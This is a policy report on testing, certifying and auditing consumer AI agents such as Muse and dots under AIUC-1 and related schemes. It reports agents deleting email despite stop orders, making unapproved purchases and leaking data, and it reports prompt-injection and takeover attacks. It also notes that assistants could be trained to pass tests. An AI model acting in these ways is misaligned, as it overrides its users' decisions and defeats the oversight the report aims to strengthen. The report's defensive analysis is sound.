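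Under the release of 15 July 2026, outside experts should test an agent at least every three months. They try to manipulate it and check whether it invents facts or uses its tools to take unauthorised actions. An auditor also reviews the company's controls once a year. TecnoAndroid reports that an agent faces about 5,000 tests. AI largely runs and analyses them, and people then make the final check.

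By the 3/*n* rule, 5,000 tests without a failure would show a failure rate below about 1 in 1,700. That would nearly meet the illustrative limit for reading mail but fall far short of the one for irreversible actions. The tests also cover several kinds of failure. If 1,000 of them concerned unauthorised actions, they could show only that such failures happen less than once in about 330 attempts.

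AIUC-1 sets no maximum failure rate. In AIUC's example of a bank testing a payment agent, the report records the test criteria, findings and remaining risk, and the bank decides whether that risk is acceptable. Unlike a bank, a household has no staff who can make that decision.

Some of the measures that matter most to a household, including human approval for sensitive actions, are also optional. The table compares AIUC-1 with failures that came to light in 2026. The last column is a judgement, since nobody has publicly tested these products against the standard.

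| Failure | Relevant part of AIUC-1 | Would a pass have prevented it? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw deleted Yue's email and ignored her orders to stop | A way for users to pause or stop the agent that works across devices | Only if the company chose this optional requirement |
| Two of Shane Mac's agents exposed his bank balances | Limits on data access and quarterly tests of tool use | Only if testers examined both agents together |
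| Instinct bought Annica Benning a bikini she says she hadn't approved | Quarterly tests for unauthorised actions | Possibly, if testers tried paying with store credit |
| A web page imitated messages from Muse's browsing tool | Quarterly attack testing | Possibly, if testers thought of a similar trick |
| NebuSec took over a Muse user's cloud computer | Access limits, with optional scans of the hosting system for known flaws | Probably not, if the flaws were new |

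Because people run OpenClaw themselves, it isn't clear who would have applied for a certificate.

The company that makes the agent pays for the certificate. Schellman's *What is AIUC-1* (2026) describes the process, which usually takes four to eight weeks. AIUC first helps the company find and fix gaps, then runs the technical tests, and an auditor does the final review. Schellman, the first firm AIUC authorised to do these audits, says it never advises the companies it assesses. That makes Schellman's review more independent, but AIUC is still testing systems it helped to prepare.

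Lenny Zeltser, a cybersecurity executive, examines the incentives behind one certification in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*. The company seeking the certificate picks the auditor and decides which agent the certificate covers. AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the tests, issues the certificate and sells insurance to certified companies. Zeltser compares this with credit rating before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies paid the agencies that rated them.

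AIUC's founders reply that their insurance business gives them a reason to be strict, because they lose money when a certified agent causes a loss. This argument holds for losses that lead to claims, but most leaks of other people's messages probably won't, so the insurer has little financial reason to prevent them.

AIUC-1 also recommends that companies limit what they publish about their systems, including performance figures, because attackers could use it. This makes sense for details of how a defence works, but a failure rate per million actions would be of little help to an attacker, and users can't compare assistants without one.

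Recent certificates have gone to business software. BlackLine announced on 18 November that it was the first "agentic financial operations platform" to earn AIUC-1 certification (Bramwell, 2026, *BlackLine Achieves AIUC-1 Certification*). The accounting firm Sensiba (2026) carried out its first AIUC-1 audit for Cresta, which provides AI for customer service. AIUC has also joined with the AICPA, the professional body for US accountants, to offer a certification aimed at business risk (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). These certificates provide little evidence about Muse and dots, which have different users and different risks.

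### Other schemes and public bodies

Google requires an outside security assessment at least once a year for apps that get broad access to Gmail and pass the mail through their own servers. The developer pays a Google-approved laboratory, and users don't see the results. The assessment covers ordinary application security, such as how the app handles logins and stores data. This is useful because most of the published faults in Muse were of this kind, but an app can pass and still follow instructions planted in the content it reads. The requirement applies to apps that use Google's official connection, so it may not cover an assistant that signs in to Gmail through a browser.

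OWASP, a non-profit that publishes software security guidance, lists the ten main risks for agentic applications, and AIUC-1 draws on that list. Testers can use the list for free to see what to look for, but OWASP doesn't test products against it or issue certificates.

CAISI doesn't yet offer a test that an assistant can pass or fail. It and its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), are still working out how to test agents. In January, CAISI asked for examples and recommendations that could inform its evaluation methods and technical guidelines (Federal Register, 2026). It would be well placed to design a shared test because it publishes what it learns and doesn't depend on fees from the companies it studies.

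The European standard ETSI EN 304 223 requires developers to test AI systems before release and operators to test them again before deployment. HackerOne's *Europe’s New AI Security Standard* adds that the tests must cover misuse and manipulation. HackerOne sells this kind of testing, so it benefits from the requirement. Requiring tests doesn't by itself establish how well a system must perform.

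In August, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre issued interim guidance that calls for each agent to have its own identity, only the permissions its task needs and a way to halt it immediately, according to Biometric Update's *FIOR AI agent gateway receives UK cyber resilience assessment*. The article also reports that the security company NCC Group checked 72 claims about version 26.2 of FIOR's product, which controls what other companies' agents may do. The published report found no unmet claims and one area of doubt, about accessibility. This is a useful model for publishing results because buyers can see which version the assessors examined and what they doubted. But the process took just under six months, and consumer assistants change much faster than that.

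Consumer and payment organisations have done less testing of assistants. Consumer Reports has published procedures for evaluating AI in consumer finance, and the Financial Conduct Authority has run its pizza-order test. Visa and American Express require records that help when a purchase is disputed, but these don't show how often an agent buys the wrong thing.

US audit measures mostly concern the companies that train the most capable models. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* describes proposals for governments to license private organisations that would certify those developers. California's law on frontier models, in force since January 2026, targets catastrophes such as incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage, so a leaked inbox or a $900 charge falls far below its threshold.

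### What the companies' own evidence is worth

Companies know their products best and can test them before anyone else. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra is more credible because it discloses that human testers found weaknesses in dots. But OpenAI chose the tests and left out the human testers' success rate, which would have been the most informative result. An outside team could fill this gap if OpenAI let it choose the attacks and publish how many people tried, for how long and how often they succeeded.

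A bug bounty shows what outsiders can find when a company pays them. Sheasha explains that Meta began with a private programme and opened it to everyone on the day Muse launched. The number of valid reports is hard to interpret because it rises with the number of people looking. A reward for a particular attack that stayed unclaimed for a year while thousands of people tried would be better evidence, especially if Meta kept raising it. Even that would be imperfect, since a criminal may earn more by using the attack than by reporting it.

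Staged releases can produce the best evidence of the three. Meta's staff used Muse from early 2026, and Sheasha admits that leaving it to run unattended "didn't always work out as planned". Staff are unusual users, but a company can also give an update to a small share of its customers first. If 100,000 customers had assistants that each took 200 irreversible actions a year, those assistants would take about 385,000 in one week. At a failure rate of 1 in 20,000, the company should expect about 19 serious failures that week, so an update that doubled the rate would be noticeable. The company would have to hear about the failures, though, and the customers would need to know that they were part of a test.

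### Evidence for each level of access

No test can rule out every attack, but a fair sceptic would want stronger evidence for assistants that could do more harm. The package of evidence below uses the illustrative limits.

| Access | Reliability trials | Attack and containment tests | Published record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading mail | 6,000 clean trials on realistic inboxes | Testers try to plant false summaries, and to get data out after assuming that the model obeys them | Fewer than 500 serious omissions or errors per million messages |
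| Reversible edits | 300 clean trials, including long sessions | Testers check that undo works in bulk and that a stop command works from any device | Fewer than 10,000 faulty edits per million |
| Irreversible actions | 60,000 clean trials | An outside team attacks the whole product for weeks and adapts to what it learns | Fewer than 50 serious failures per million actions |
| Payments | 1,500 clean trials with a $50 cap, or 150,000 without | Testers try to exceed the cap through every payment route, including saved cards and store credit | Fewer than 2,000 failures per million payments with the cap, or 20 without |

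The attack team should test the finished product, including its memory, browser, connected accounts and approval prompts, because testing the model alone would have missed NebuSec's attack. Having experts answer the approval prompts would also give misleading results, so ordinary people should answer them, ideally while busy with something else.

Containment tests like Muruaga's assume that the attacker already controls the model. The method is quick because testers don't have to write a persuasive email, and the results don't go out of date when attackers find better wording. But Muruaga's guarantees also assume that attackers can't break the software that enforces the rules or carry their influence from one session to the next. NebuSec reached Muse's Sentinel, and Muse has a long-term memory, so security testers also need to attack the barriers themselves.

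Muruaga's design limits how many irreversible actions an agent may take in a session, and the agent can't raise the limit. Testers could check such a limit in minutes. With a limit of 20 deletions, Yue's assistant would have deleted 20 emails rather than hundreds, whatever happened to her instruction.

A company doesn't need to repeat the whole package after every change. AIUC recommends a targeted assessment when a company can show which parts of the system are unaffected. Connecting a new calendar service might require testing that service's permissions and how it works with the other services. Switching to a new model would require repeating almost the whole package, because the model could change how the assistant behaves in any task.

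### Publishing incident rates

Laboratory tests can't show how often criminals attack or how people use their assistants, so companies would have to publish how many failures occurred in everyday use and how many actions their assistants took. Both numbers are needed because 10,000 failures in 100 million actions is one-tenth the failure rate of 1,000 failures in a million.

AIUC proposes a common way to classify incidents by cause, type of failure, consequence and time to detection. It would also count near misses, which are events that could have caused harm but didn't because somebody noticed or a control worked. If a $25 limit blocks a $900 payment, that is a near miss. Near misses should be more common than losses in a well-protected system, so a company that notices a sudden rise in them after an update could catch a problem before many people are hurt.

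The figures will be too low if failures go unnoticed or unreported. Suppose a company records 400 serious failures in 40 million irreversible actions. That is 10 per million, well within the limit of 50 per million. If users notice and report only one failure in ten, the true rate is 100 per million, twice the limit.

A random sample of 60,000 actions could distinguish a failure rate of 100 per million from a rate of 10 per million. The company should find about six failures at the higher rate and probably none or one at the lower rate. Reviewers would have to read private messages to check the actions themselves, so it would be better to ask 60,000 users about one recent action each. With 10 million users, fewer than one in 100 would get a question. Users can't see some failures, such as a leak, so the company also has to examine its own records of where data went.

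Outsiders need a way to trust those records. AIUC advises relying on records of the data a model read, the tools it used and the approvals it received, rather than on the model's own account of its reasoning, which may not match what it did. A new specification called TRACE, which the Linux Foundation took on in August, uses special hardware to produce records that are hard to alter, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Linux Foundation Introduces TRACE Standard for AI Runtime Evidence*. The Cloud Security Alliance's AARM specification requires software to check each action before it happens and issue a signed receipt. Airia (2026), which sells such software, says fewer than ten platforms conform to AARM. A receipt proves that a check took place, but the check can still reach the wrong decision.

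Companies have little reason to publish bad figures when their rivals publish nothing. A regulator could change that by requiring the same figures from all of them. Meta's reporting scheme with the UK's Information Commissioner's Office could be a start if the office publishes the results.

### The case against certification

A certificate could make people trust an assistant more than the evidence justifies, just as the warnings in Li and Dai's experiment led some people to trust a compromised assistant more. AIUC itself warns that relying on a few certifiers or testing methods can create "correlated false confidence". If thousands of companies depended on the same 5,000 tests, they could all miss the same weakness.

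A more specific label than a single badge would reduce this problem. It could give the date when testers examined an app's ability to read mail, the version they tested, and the failure rate they found. It could show just as clearly that nobody has tested the app's payments. Most users won't read the details, but app stores and email providers could use them to decide which permissions to offer.

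Companies may also train their assistants to pass the test. This is harder when the tests change each time, stay secret until the testers use them, and include people who adapt their attacks. Outsiders can't check whether secret tests are any good, but the testers could publish each set after retiring it.

Small companies would find the cost harder to bear. Repeating the 60,000 trials every month would cost about $130,000 a year at 18 cents per trial. That is a little over a cent per user for a company with 10 million users, but $130 per user for a startup with 1,000, or more than half of a $240 subscription, before paying any auditor. The startup's users would also take only about 200,000 irreversible actions a year, so it would take a long time to learn much from its incident record.

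The requirements could be lighter for assistants that can do less harm. At the same price, the 1,500 trials for capped payments would cost $270. A small company could start with capped payments or a short list of approved recipients and pay for larger tests as it grows. It shouldn't get a looser limit for the same permission for being small, since a leaked message does the same damage whoever built the assistant. Public bodies such as CAISI could reduce the cost by providing shared tests.

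Certificates also go out of date quickly. Zeltser points out that an AIUC-1 certificate reflects only the annual audit, and advises buyers to ask for the latest quarterly results. Few consumers could do that, so those results would have to be public. A certificate could also expire automatically when the company replaces the model, which would give the company a reason to retest before the update.

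The hardest problem to fix is that companies choose and pay their own assessors. AI Frontiers proposes requiring liability insurance instead, so that insurers would lose money if they misjudged the risk. Insurers would have good reason to examine payment failures closely but, like AIUC, less reason to care about leaks that never lead to a claim. For those leaks, a regulator could choose the assessors and collect their fees from the companies, so that assessors wouldn't lose customers by reporting serious faults.
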